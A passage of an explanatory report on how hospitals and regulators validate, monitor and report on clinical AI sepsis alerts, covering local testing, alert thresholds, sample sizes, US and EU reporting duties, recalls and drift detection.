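Wong and colleagues suggest several causes. The model is probably better at spotting infections that patients already have when they arrive than the harder-to-predict ones they develop in hospital. The Michigan and Oregon data came only from large referral centres, which treat more complex patients and keep them longer. The sites also differed in how quickly they could get a blood count.

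The mix of patients in the calculation probably matters too. Half of the encounters at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, so many must have been brief emergency visits by low-risk patients, whom a model can easily rank below sicker ones. At Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, about two-thirds of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. The same model had an AUC of 0.89 overall there, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. A hospital that wants the alert for its wards should therefore look at results for admitted patients.

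The 60% sensitivity leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. All four systems had first fitted the model to their own records, so the study cannot show how it performs without that step.

### Testing on past records

Local validation begins with the data. At Mass General Brigham, the team matched each of the model's inputs to a field in the hospital's own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. It then tested the model on patients from 2024. Testing on the 2023 patients would have made the model look better than it was, because it had been trained on their outcomes.

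The team also had to decide who counted as having sepsis. The 198,494 encounters in its test included 5,832 cases under the main research definition, 3,881 under a public health surveillance definition and 2,366 under one based on Medicare's quality rules. The share of flagged encounters that met the definition of sepsis ranged from 5.9% to 11.4%, depending on the definition used. The researchers reviewed 35 patient records by hand to check that their database queries had applied the definitions correctly.

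It is easy to get the timing wrong when testing software on past records. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 9:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 10:15. If the database files the result under 9:00, the model will receive it 75 minutes earlier in the test than it would on a ward.

The next check is calibration, or whether predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should turn out to have the condition. An Epic score of 60, however, does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. When the researchers treated the scores as probabilities, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was about five percentage points, which is larger than the overall sepsis rate of 2.9% of encounters.

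Poor calibration does less damage if staff see only an alert than if they see the software's score and read it as a probability, because the hospital can choose the alert threshold from its own results.

### Choosing the alert threshold

For Mass General Brigham, a score of 9 gave the best statistical balance between sensitivity and specificity. At that threshold, the model caught 82.4% of sepsis cases and flagged 21.2% of all encounters, or about 250 a day across the nine hospitals. For every case it caught, it also flagged nearly eight patients without sepsis.

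Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the hospital values a caught case against a false alert. Statisticians express the trade-off as net benefit:

net benefit = (correct alerts ÷ patients) − w × (false alerts ÷ patients)

Here, w is the harm of one false alert as a fraction of the benefit of one caught case. Per 1,000 encounters, the threshold of 9 produces about 24 correct alerts and 188 false ones. If w is 1/20, the net benefit equals that of about 15 caught cases with no false alerts. If w is 1/5, the net benefit is negative, and the hospital would be better off without the alert.

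The formula's result is only as reliable as the value of w, which hospitals have seldom measured. Catching a case of sepsis is also less useful if the doctor already suspected it.

A single threshold may not suit every patient. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was a score of 18, and more than a third of them would still have reached it. The choice of threshold can also change which patients get attention. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested a different model on 99,492 records from US hospitals and found that moving the threshold could reverse up to 49.1% of its decisions.

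### The silent trial

A silent trial can test whether the live data feed works, which a test on past records cannot do. Mass General Brigham ran a silent trial from March 17 to August 31, 2024. At the threshold of 9, the median warning came 3.4 hours before sepsis, but a quarter came less than an hour before.

In a silent test, staff do not see the scores, so the software cannot influence the results. In the four-system study, staff were already receiving alerts, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so some alerts may have counted as correct partly because of the orders they prompted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch,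 which is somewhat reassuring.

A silent trial can also test whether staff would learn anything new from the alert. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the AUC for the research definition did not fall much when the researchers counted only scores from before staff ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order because they suspect sepsis. The revised model therefore seems to depend less on doctors' actions than the first one did, though it probably still depends on them to some extent.

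Patients in a silent trial get their usual care. The hospital should still decide beforehand what its researchers must do if they notice a high score for a patient whom nobody is treating.

### Testing with staff, then on a few wards

Accurate scores do not guarantee good decisions, so the next test involves the nurses and doctors who will receive the alerts. The simulated ward that Festor and colleagues used in London is a good model. A hospital could give nurses a simulated shift with several patients, competing tasks and some wrong or missing alerts, then record how quickly they respond, which errors they catch and whether they notice an outdated blood test. Night staff should take part, since they may have fewer colleagues to ask.

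A usability test can have few participants if its aim is to find faults in the design. FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends that a manufacturer's final usability test include at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. A problem that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people. But 15 nurses are far too few to measure how often staff will catch the software's errors.

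The hospital can then switch the alert on for one or two wards. It should write down in advance what would make it stop, such as a failed data feed, response times beyond a set limit or a patient harmed because staff took the lack of an alert as reassurance. One such injury may justify a pause. Criteria based on percentages need more alerts to be reliable. Suppose 15% of alerts are correct in the long run and the hospital will stop if the observed share falls below 10%. If it checks after 20 alerts, it has an 18% chance of stopping through bad luck alone, compared with about 6% after 100 alerts.

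A limited launch is also the first chance to find out whether patients benefit. One before-and-after study of an alert based on the first Epic model reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital. However, it identified patients from billing codes, and staff looking harder for sepsis may record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's care improves. Randomly assigning patients, as in the 598-patient emergency trial described earlier, is more reliable. A hospital with enough wards could instead randomise the order in which wards get the alert.

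### How many patients a hospital needs

Sensitivity is hard to measure because only patients with the condition count towards it. The approximate number of cases needed is:

cases = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity of about 80% and a margin of five percentage points either way, the hospital needs 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0025, or 246, sepsis cases. If 5% of patients have sepsis, it needs 4,920 patients to find that many. A hospital with 2,000 eligible patients a year would need about two and a half years to reach that number.

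| Margin of error | Sepsis cases needed | Patients needed at 5% prevalence | Years at 2,000 patients a year | Years if prevalence is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 1,240 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| ±7.5 points | 110 | 2,200 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 4,920 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 13,660 | 6.8 | 17.1 |

The wait also depends on how sepsis is defined. Two of Mass General Brigham's hospitals are critical access hospitals, which are small and usually rural. In five and a half months, they together had 102 sepsis cases under the research definition and 19 under the Medicare-based one. At those rates, they would need just over a year to reach 246 cases under the research definition and about six years under the Medicare-based one.

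Checking the software's performance for particular groups of patients is even harder. The whole nine-hospital system recorded only 36 sepsis cases among patients it listed as multiracial or other. If the true sensitivity were 80%, an estimate from 36 cases would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

Other measurements take much less time. After six months, the hospital with 2,000 patients a year would have data on about 1,000 people, 50 of them with sepsis. If the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the hospital could estimate the share of patients who trigger alerts to within about two points, but the sensitivity only to within about 11 points. It would therefore know whether its nurses could handle the alerts long before it knew how many cases the software missed.

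Past records can supply several years of cases at once, though the oldest may reflect different tests and treatments. The formula is only a starting point. Mass General Brigham used a published method by Riley and colleagues, which also considers how precisely a study can estimate calibration and the AUC.

### What pooling hides

Small hospitals can reach the required number of cases by combining their data with other hospitals', but the combined result can hide poor performance at one of them. Suppose a large hospital has 200 sepsis cases and the software catches 88% of them, while a small one has 50 cases and the software catches 60%. The combined sensitivity is 82% across 250 cases, which looks precise and satisfactory even though the software misses two in five cases at the small hospital.

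Mass General Brigham's results show a milder form of the problem. The AUC for the research definition was almost the same at its academic (0.88), community (0.90) and critical access (0.89) hospitals. But sepsis was more than four times as common at the academic hospitals as at the critical access ones, so if they all used the same threshold, a much larger share of alerts would probably be false at the critical access hospitals.

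Pooling data can mislead within a single hospital too. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95.1% of clinical variables were significantly associated with sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, but only 37.7% in its intensive care unit. Significance depends partly on how many patients each department has, so the contrast may exaggerate the medical difference. The study also found that machine-learning models kept their performance across departments better than fixed-rule scores did. At Mass General Brigham, however, the AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

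One compromise is a hierarchical statistical model, which estimates the software's performance at each hospital separately but pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average. This works well if the hospitals are broadly alike, but it will make an unusual small hospital look more typical than it is. Hospitals that pool data should therefore report each site's results next to the combined figure, even when the margins of error are wide.

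### What regulators require

Article 10(4) of the AI Act comes closest to a rule about testing for the setting. As far as the system's intended purpose requires, training, validation and test data must take into account the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the provider intends the system to be used. Under Article 42, a system is presumed to comply with this rule if the provider trained and tested it on data that reflect that setting.

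The duty falls on the provider before sale, so "setting" can hardly mean every hospital that might buy the software. A provider could presumably comply by using data from several European emergency departments, even if a particular department using the software has a slow laboratory. Article 26(4) requires deployers to ensure that input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. A hospital would therefore have to fix a faulty data feed, but would not have to measure how many sepsis cases the software misses.

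FDA's expectations for devices also concern the maker's evidence. The *Good Machine Learning Practice* principles, which FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021, call for data that represent the intended patients, test data independent of the training data, and testing under clinically relevant conditions. The principles are not binding and do not call for a new test at each hospital.

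Until recently, a separate US rule, known as HTI-1, gave hospitals some of the information they need for such a test. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record systems, and hospitals rely on that certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these attributes covered who built and paid for the tool, its training data, its known risks, its validation and the plan for monitoring it. Some attributes concerned validity and fairness in local data, but developers could mark these as unavailable. Developers also had to apply risk management to their predictive tools.

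ONC finalised a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026, that removes both the transparency attributes for predictive tools and the risk-management duty from December 28. ONC had proposed to cut 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule cuts only 14, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026), but it still drops the transparency requirements.

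ONC argues that clinicians rarely opened this information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms falls under FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that hospitals' purchasing, safety and governance teams were the ones who needed the information, and that they read it before the software reaches a ward.

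That objection is convincing. A nurse with a sepsis alert has no reason to open a description of the training data, but a team planning a local validation needs to know which patients the developer left out. The team can still demand this information in the purchase contract. A large health system will probably get it, but a small hospital has less bargaining power. FDA's rules will not secure the information for tools outside the device definition.

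### How many hospitals test locally

*Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their record system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

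These figures may overstate how much testing hospitals do, because they are self-reported and a "yes" could mean anything from one check on past records to a full silent trial. Hospitals were more likely to test if they developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system. An independent hospital with low margins is therefore less likely to test its software, and if it is also small, it will need the longest to collect enough cases for a test.

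### Should hospitals repeat the test?

In a 2023 paper, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Alexey Youssef and colleagues proposed that each hospital test a model before using it and retest it at intervals. Good results at several hospitals do not guarantee good results at the next one, and a result from last year may no longer hold.

The Epic studies support much of this argument. A buyer who knew only that the revised model had an AUC of 0.92 at MetroHealth would have expected too much of it at Michigan. But the published external validations of the first version also revealed weaknesses that concerned every customer, including hospitals with no statisticians. Private local tests would have done this less well, because many hospitals would have had to discover the same faults separately.

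The sample-size problem also affects repeated tests. Suppose the software's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70% at the hospital with 2,000 patients and 100 sepsis cases a year. Comparing one year's cases with the next year's would detect the change less than 40% of the time, so annual testing could falsely reassure the hospital.

A full annual validation therefore makes sense for large health systems, but much less for a small hospital on its own. A small hospital can still run a silent trial before launch to find data faults and measure the workload, and can repeat it after installing a new laboratory system or updating the software. It will have to rely mostly on pooled results from similar hospitals to estimate the number of missed cases.

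## How do regulators find out that a deployed system has become unsafe?

Regulators usually find out because someone reports harm. For example, a hospital tells the manufacturer that software may have contributed to a patient's injury, and the manufacturer tells the regulator. The other route is active monitoring, in which the manufacturer or the hospital keeps measuring the software's performance and investigates when it declines.

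Incident reports can reveal that a device has broken, but they are a poor way to discover that a sepsis alert now misses 30% of cases rather than 20%. Some missed cases are normal, so no single one reveals the change. Monitoring can detect it, but needs data from many patients. A useful alert also changes how patients are treated, which distorts the records that the hospital needs to judge the alert.

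### Who must tell whom

Suppose a hospital laboratory changes the code it uses for complete blood counts, and the sepsis alert stops receiving new results. For three weeks, the alert scores patients using old results. It fails to flag one patient, who goes into septic shock and survives with lasting kidney damage.

In the United States, the hospital must tell the manufacturer about a serious injury within ten working days. If the patient dies, it must tell the FDA as well. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the manufacturer's own duty to report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The manufacturer normally has 30 days, or five working days if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public. A user's error can also make an event reportable,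 so the manufacturer may still have to report an event that was partly the laboratory's fault.

If the hospital had spotted the old results on the first day, before anyone was harmed, it could have fixed the data feed without telling anyone, because US law does not require hospitals to report malfunctions that have hurt no one. Other hospitals using the same software would not have learned about the problem.

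A manufacturer that decides to fix the problem may have to carry out a recall. A recall can include correcting a device where it is, so a hospital with recalled software may only need to install an update. The manufacturer must tell FDA within ten working days if it makes a correction to reduce a risk to health. FDA can order a recall but rarely does, since most manufacturers act voluntarily.

EU device law requires more of manufacturers. They must actively collect data on a device's performance throughout its use, under a plan that includes indicators and threshold values. They must report serious incidents to the national authority and send users a field safety notice when they take corrective action. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. This last duty is the closest device law comes to a rule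 about drift, but it relies on counts of incidents, which leave out a missed case of sepsis if nobody connects it to the software.

Article 26(5) of the AI Act also requires the hospital, as the deployer, to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor and the authority. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

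| | United States | EU device law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tells manufacturer | Death or serious injury, within 10 working days | No EU-wide duty, though national law may impose one | Serious incident, immediately |
| Hospital tells regulator | Death, within 10 working days | Member states must encourage reporting | Serious incident or suspected risk |
| Manufacturer tells regulator | Usually within 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | Within 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a serious public health threat | Usually within 15 days, or 10 for a death |

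For medical devices, however, Article 73 limits the provider's reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. The provider would therefore report the kidney damage under device law. An alert that missed far more cases in one ethnic group might count as unlawful discrimination and require a report under the Act, but only if someone had compared the groups.

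Article 26(5) also leaves a gap, because the duty to suspend applies when use *in accordance with the instructions* may create a risk. If the instructions require up-to-date blood counts, the hospital in the example was not following them, so it could argue that this duty never arose. Continuing to run the alert would be foolish, but the Act should be clearer on this.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime. Deployers may supply some of this data, but the Act does not give hospitals a general duty to send patient outcomes. Hospitals must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them. A hospital that would need two and a half years to measure the system's sensitivity precisely could have deleted most of the relevant logs by then.

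For medical devices, these duties start in August 2028, at the same time as the other high-risk rules. If legislators move devices to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's monitoring duties will not apply to them directly, but the monitoring duties in device law still will.

### What adverse-event reports miss

The FDA stores reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%.

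This does not mean the two products are especially dangerous. Their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, and MAUDE has no figures on how often people use each device. Ten reports would be reassuring if the software handled a million patients, but not if it handled 500.

The reports are also incomplete. All 943 lacked the location of the event, 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. Location is missing from about 90% of reports on medical devices in general, but it matters more for software whose performance depends on the setting. FDA could not use these reports to find out whether an alert fails more often on general wards than in emergency departments.

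The categories are unreliable too. Only two reports recorded a death, and in both the reporter said the device was not to blame. In another report, recorded as an injury, software that analyses blood flow in the heart had apparently missed a patient's disease, and the manufacturer traced the error to one of its human analysts. A platform that sends patient alarms to clinicians had only two reports, which would put it near the bottom of a ranking by number of reports, but both were about emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

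Better forms would fix some of this, but not errors that only appear across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom are ill. No individual prediction is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. But the device is badly miscalibrated, and FDA's reporting system has no category for that.

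Staff also have little reason to report software that is merely useless. A nurse who learns to ignore a sepsis alert is no longer slowed down by it, and is unlikely to think of the alert as malfunctioning. The manufacturer may take the lack of complaints as a sign that the software works.

Babic and colleagues propose adding quarterly updates in which manufacturers report significant changes to their training data or to the conditions of use. These updates would give FDA some warning of drift before an injury. But manufacturers can only report changes they know about, and in the example above only the laboratory knew that it had changed a code.

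The patient-safety nonprofit ECRI has extended its own reporting network to cover AI. It asks clinicians to report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error or introduced a risk, and shares its findings with whoever sent the report. These reports should cover near misses that hospitals need not report to FDA, as well as problems with software that is not a medical device. But reporting is voluntary, so most reports will come from hospitals that already take the problem seriously.

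### What recalls add

A recall is better evidence of a fault than a single report, because the manufacturer has usually investigated. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA authorised up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days.

The researchers also searched MAUDE for reports and the websites of regulators in 18 European countries for safety notices, and found neither for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They may have missed some matches because they searched by product and company name. A manufacturer can also discover a fault through its own tests, which is better than waiting for an injury. Even so, a regulator who relied on these two public sources would have had no warning of about half the recalls.

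Twelve of the recalled products had problems with how people used the device, making this the most common kind of problem among them. Ren and colleagues conclude that such problems were the most frequent trigger for recalls, but their data show only that the same devices had both, so some of the recalls may have had other causes. Safety notices have another weakness as a predictor of recalls, because manufacturers issue them to announce corrective action, and a notice may be little more than the European announcement of the same recall.

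Standalone software had a recall rate of 2.1%, compared with 12.1% for software combined with hardware. Standalone software may be safer because it has no parts to wear out, but its faults may also be harder to notice. The study can't separate these two explanations, so a low recall rate is weak evidence that a sepsis alert works well.

Devices without a clinical performance study had a recall rate of 7.8%, against 2.6% for those with one. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) also examined whether missing validation was associated with recalls. Its findings fit with this difference: TechTarget reports that the recalls it studied mostly involved publicly traded companies and devices without clinical validation. However, the difference became uncertain when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features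 of the devices. They estimated that devices with missing information about a clinical study were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with a study, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52.

Recall counts probably understate the number of faults. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that Lee and colleagues left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls. If a manufacturer improves a weak model in a routine release, these studies don't count it.

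### How active monitoring works

IMDRF's April 2026 draft separates continuous, often automatic work, such as logging and alarms, from structured studies that use the logs to answer particular questions about safety and usefulness. A hospital monitoring its sepsis alert needs both and can build them up in steps.

The hospital checks the system's inputs by recording how many patients have a current blood count, how old the results are and whether the values are plausible. With these checks, it would have noticed the laboratory's new code within a day or so, without waiting to see who developed sepsis. IMDRF suggests logging the inputs, outputs, times, user actions and model version together so that investigators can reconstruct what the software did.

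A change in the number of alerts can be a sign that a deployed system has become unsafe. A sudden drop may mean that a data feed has failed, and a sudden rise may mean that staff cannot keep up. Alert counts also vary by season, because hospitals have more infections in winter.

A hospital can check its sepsis alerts by comparing them with patient outcomes. Someone has to establish which patients had sepsis, using the same definition every month. The hospital can then track the share of alerts that were correct, the share of cases caught and how early the warnings came.

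If clinicians often override software whose model appears to be performing normally, IMDRF suggests investigating. The alerts may be accurate but arrive too late, or go to the wrong nurse. A very low override rate may also indicate a problem, since staff may have stopped checking.

**Decide which changes matter.** Hospitals can do this with a control chart, which plots a measure over time between limits that chance alone would seldom cross. For the share of alerts that are correct, the usual limits are:

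limits = p ± 3 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

Here, p is the normal share of alerts that are correct and n is the number of alerts in each period. With 200 alerts a month, of which 15% are normally correct, the limits are about 7.4% and 22.6%. If the true share falls to 10%, each month has only about a 9% chance of dropping below the lower limit, so the hospital could easily wait a year for a signal.

Combining months makes a decline much easier to detect. The total for three months has tighter limits, and a fall to 10% would cross the lower limit about two-thirds of the time. Other charts carry forward each month's shortfall, so small but persistent declines add up. Setting the limits at two standard deviations instead of three would also detect the fall sooner, with a nearly 50% chance in the first month, but it would produce more false alarms. If a hospital kept 20 such charts, each with a 1.5%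 chance of a false alarm per month, it would have about a one in four chance of at least one false alarm in any given month. The people who monitor the alert can then also develop alert fatigue.

At a small hospital with 20 alerts a month, by contrast, the lower limit is below zero, so the chart could not signal a fall even if every alert in a month were false.

IMDRF recommends deciding in advance which changes will lead to an investigation, a safeguard or a new version of the model. For example, a failed data feed might justify switching off the alert at once, while a modest fall in accuracy might justify a review of 50 patient records.

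**The software can be suspended or rolled back to an earlier version.** A rollback works if an update caused the problem, provided that someone kept the previous version and knows which version each site has. It would not fix the problem caused by the laboratory's new code, because the old version would receive the same outdated results. The hospital would have to return to manual screening until it repaired the feed.

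Somebody also needs the authority to take an unsafe system offline. At a conference in November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide who has that authority before they start using a device. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) separates three decisions: overriding one output, suspending the software across a unit and declaring it safe to restart. The last may be the hardest to assign, because the manager who most wants the software back is probably not the best judge of whether the fault is gone.

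| Measure | When it can reveal a problem | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or outdated inputs | Hours or days | Good data do not guarantee good predictions |
| Number of alerts | Days or weeks | Sepsis may have become more or less common |
| Override rate | Weeks | A low rate may mean that staff have stopped checking |
| Share of alerts that are correct | Months | It changes with prevalence and the definition of sepsis |
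| Share of cases caught | Months or years | Treatment prevents some of the cases |

### When a useful alert looks like a bad one

The last row of the table is a problem even for a hospital with many patients. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without an alert. The software flags 80 of them, and treatment prompted by the alerts prevents 40 of those from deteriorating. The hospital then records only 60 patients who deteriorated, 40 of whom had an alert. The software appears to have caught 67% of cases, although its true sensitivity is 80%.

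The alerts for the 40 patients who benefited now look like false alarms. The hospital counts 40 correct alerts instead of 80 from the same total, so the share that seem correct falls by half.

More generally, if s is the true sensitivity and e is the share of flagged cases that treatment prevents:

apparent sensitivity = s × (1 − e) ÷ (1 − s × e)

| Flagged cases that treatment prevents | Patients who deteriorate | Of those, flagged | Apparent sensitivity |
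|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 25% | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| 50% | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| 75% | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The software looks worse as staff get better at responding to its alerts. A hospital that sent its nurses on a sepsis course could see the model's apparent sensitivity drop and wrongly conclude that the model had drifted.

The reverse mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the true sensitivity falls to 70% and exhausted staff stop acting on the alerts. All 100 patients now deteriorate, 70 of them with an alert, so the apparent sensitivity rises from 67% to 70% even though both the software and the care have become worse. The hospital would notice only if it also tracked the number of patients who deteriorate, which has risen from 60 to 100.

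Alerts can also bias results upwards by prompting the orders that count towards the definition of sepsis, as in the four-system study of Epic's model. A hospital therefore can't correct its results just by adding a few points.

Hiding the alert for a random group of patients would give a cleaner answer, because their records would show what happens under usual care, as in a silent trial. But to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points, the hospital would need about 246 patients who deteriorate in the hidden group. The software would silently flag about 197 of them, and if showing the alert would have prevented harm to half of those, about 98 patients would suffer avoidable harm. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve that once there is good evidence that the alert works. A randomised launch is much easier to defend before such evidence exists.

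A hospital could hide alerts only for patients whose scores are just above the threshold, where the benefit is most doubtful. This puts fewer patients at risk, but reveals little about patients with higher scores. Statisticians can instead use treatment records to estimate what would have happened without the alert. This puts nobody at extra risk, but the estimate may be wrong if doctors decided whom to treat based on signs of illness that aren't in the records.

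The most practical option is probably for clinicians to review a sample of records without knowing which patients had an alert, and judge who was developing sepsis at the time. This is slow, reviewers will disagree about some patients, and early treatment may have removed the signs they are looking for. But it gives the hospital a check that doesn't depend entirely on the final outcome.

### Changing the software without a new application

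When monitoring shows a decline, the manufacturer may want to retrain the model. It can do so without a new application if FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the manufacturer may make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks.

FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI software in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance for AI-Enabled Device Software*) and issued the current version on August 18, 2025. The guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). According to IMDRF, plans can cover local adaptation, either by choosing among settings the manufacturer has already validated or by retraining the model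 on a site's own data.

For a sepsis alert, a plan might allow retraining every year if the new version does at least as well as the old one on a separate set of patients. Updating the model under the plan is much faster than submitting a new application, which matters if the existing model is getting worse. But somebody still has to notice the decline, because the plan only authorises a response to it.

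The feedback problem can also affect the new version. The 40 patients whom treatment saved will appear in the training data as people who looked ill and never deteriorated. A model trained on these records may give similar patients lower scores, and so stop flagging the patients whom the alert helps most. Testing the new version on records from the same period would not reveal the mistake, because they contain the same distortion. A good plan should therefore specify how the manufacturer will account for treatment that followed an alert.

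### FDA's unfinished rules on monitoring

FDA set out a broader approach in January 2025 in a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft covers the whole life of a device, including its user interface, risks and data (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). In it, FDA recommends that manufacturers who rely on monitoring to control a risk describe their monitoring plans in the application, including how they will detect changes in performance, look for the causes and inform users.

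The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that FDA had the guidance on its second-priority list for fiscal year 2026 and has since moved it to the first. *AI as health care*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, says that FDA increasingly expects robust monitoring for problems such as drift. Manufacturers would be wise to take that expectation seriously when dealing with the agency, but neither draft nor final guidance creates a legal duty.

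In autumn 2025, FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including practical ways to detect, assess and reduce changes over time (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*). It received more than 100 responses. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies wanted FDA to use its existing rules.

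The companies argue that manufacturers already need quality management systems and can monitor AI through them, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. This would avoid duplicate paperwork, and a quality system can include a control chart. But the existing rules have produced a database in which none of 943 reports gives a location, so the companies would need to explain what they would do differently.

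The American Hospital Association asked FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to consider the limited resources of rural and safety-net hospitals, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The association has an interest in limiting its members' work, but a small hospital with 20 alerts a month could spend a lot on monitoring accuracy and learn almost nothing.

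In late 2026, FDA funded some of the missing infrastructure by contracting ECRI to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices (ECRI, 2026). *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data and publish interactive dashboards. If data collection follows recruitment, the first full results may not appear until 2028. Hospitals that volunteer are also likely to have better data and more staff than those that don't, so the dashboards may overstate how well the devices perform elsewhere.

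### Must anyone report results site by site?

None of these laws and documents gives manufacturers a general duty to report how well their software performs at each hospital. EU device law and Article 72 of the AI Act require them to collect and analyse performance data, but not to break the results down by site. The IMDRF draft comes closest. It calls for performance indicators by deployment site "where feasible", but states that it is neither regulation nor guidance.

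FDA can go further in individual cases. Under section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a marketed device (Paragon Health Institute, *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, 2025). FDA could presumably ask for results by hospital, but it would first need a reason to single out the product, and the overall figures may not provide one.

Suppose 50 hospitals of equal size use the same sepsis alert, which normally catches 80% of cases. If the laboratory at one hospital changes its code and the alert there then catches only 20%, sensitivity across all 50 hospitals falls to 78.8%, a change too small for anyone to notice.

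Small hospitals have too few cases to report sensitivity usefully, but they can still report missing inputs and alert rates. A manufacturer could collect these two measures automatically from every hospital, if its contracts and privacy law allow it. Larger pooled studies could then estimate how many cases the system misses.

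## How much supervision does a system need when it acts or answers open-ended questions?

A system needs more supervision when it does more without waiting for a person and when its mistakes can cause more harm. The FDA applied this principle in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. It is much less clear how much evidence a regulator should want before allowing less supervision.

The sepsis alert takes a known set of inputs and returns a number, so a hospital can test it on old records. Suppose the hospital instead gives its nurses a chat assistant that can read patient records. One nurse asks whether a patient might have sepsis, another asks how much fluid to give, and a third pastes in a letter from another hospital. Nobody can list all these inputs in advance, and the assistant may give different answers to the same question.

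Staff can also easily use the assistant for something its maker never intended. For example, a nurse can ask it about a dose even if the maker sells it for summarising records. In the EU, a hospital that adopted a new high-risk use could become the provider, but a nurse's one-off question hardly amounts to the hospital adopting a new use.

An agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps, may act without waiting for approval. A nurse can ignore bad advice from a system, but if an agent has already ordered the wrong drug, someone has to notice before the patient receives it.

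### What FDA published, and what it did not

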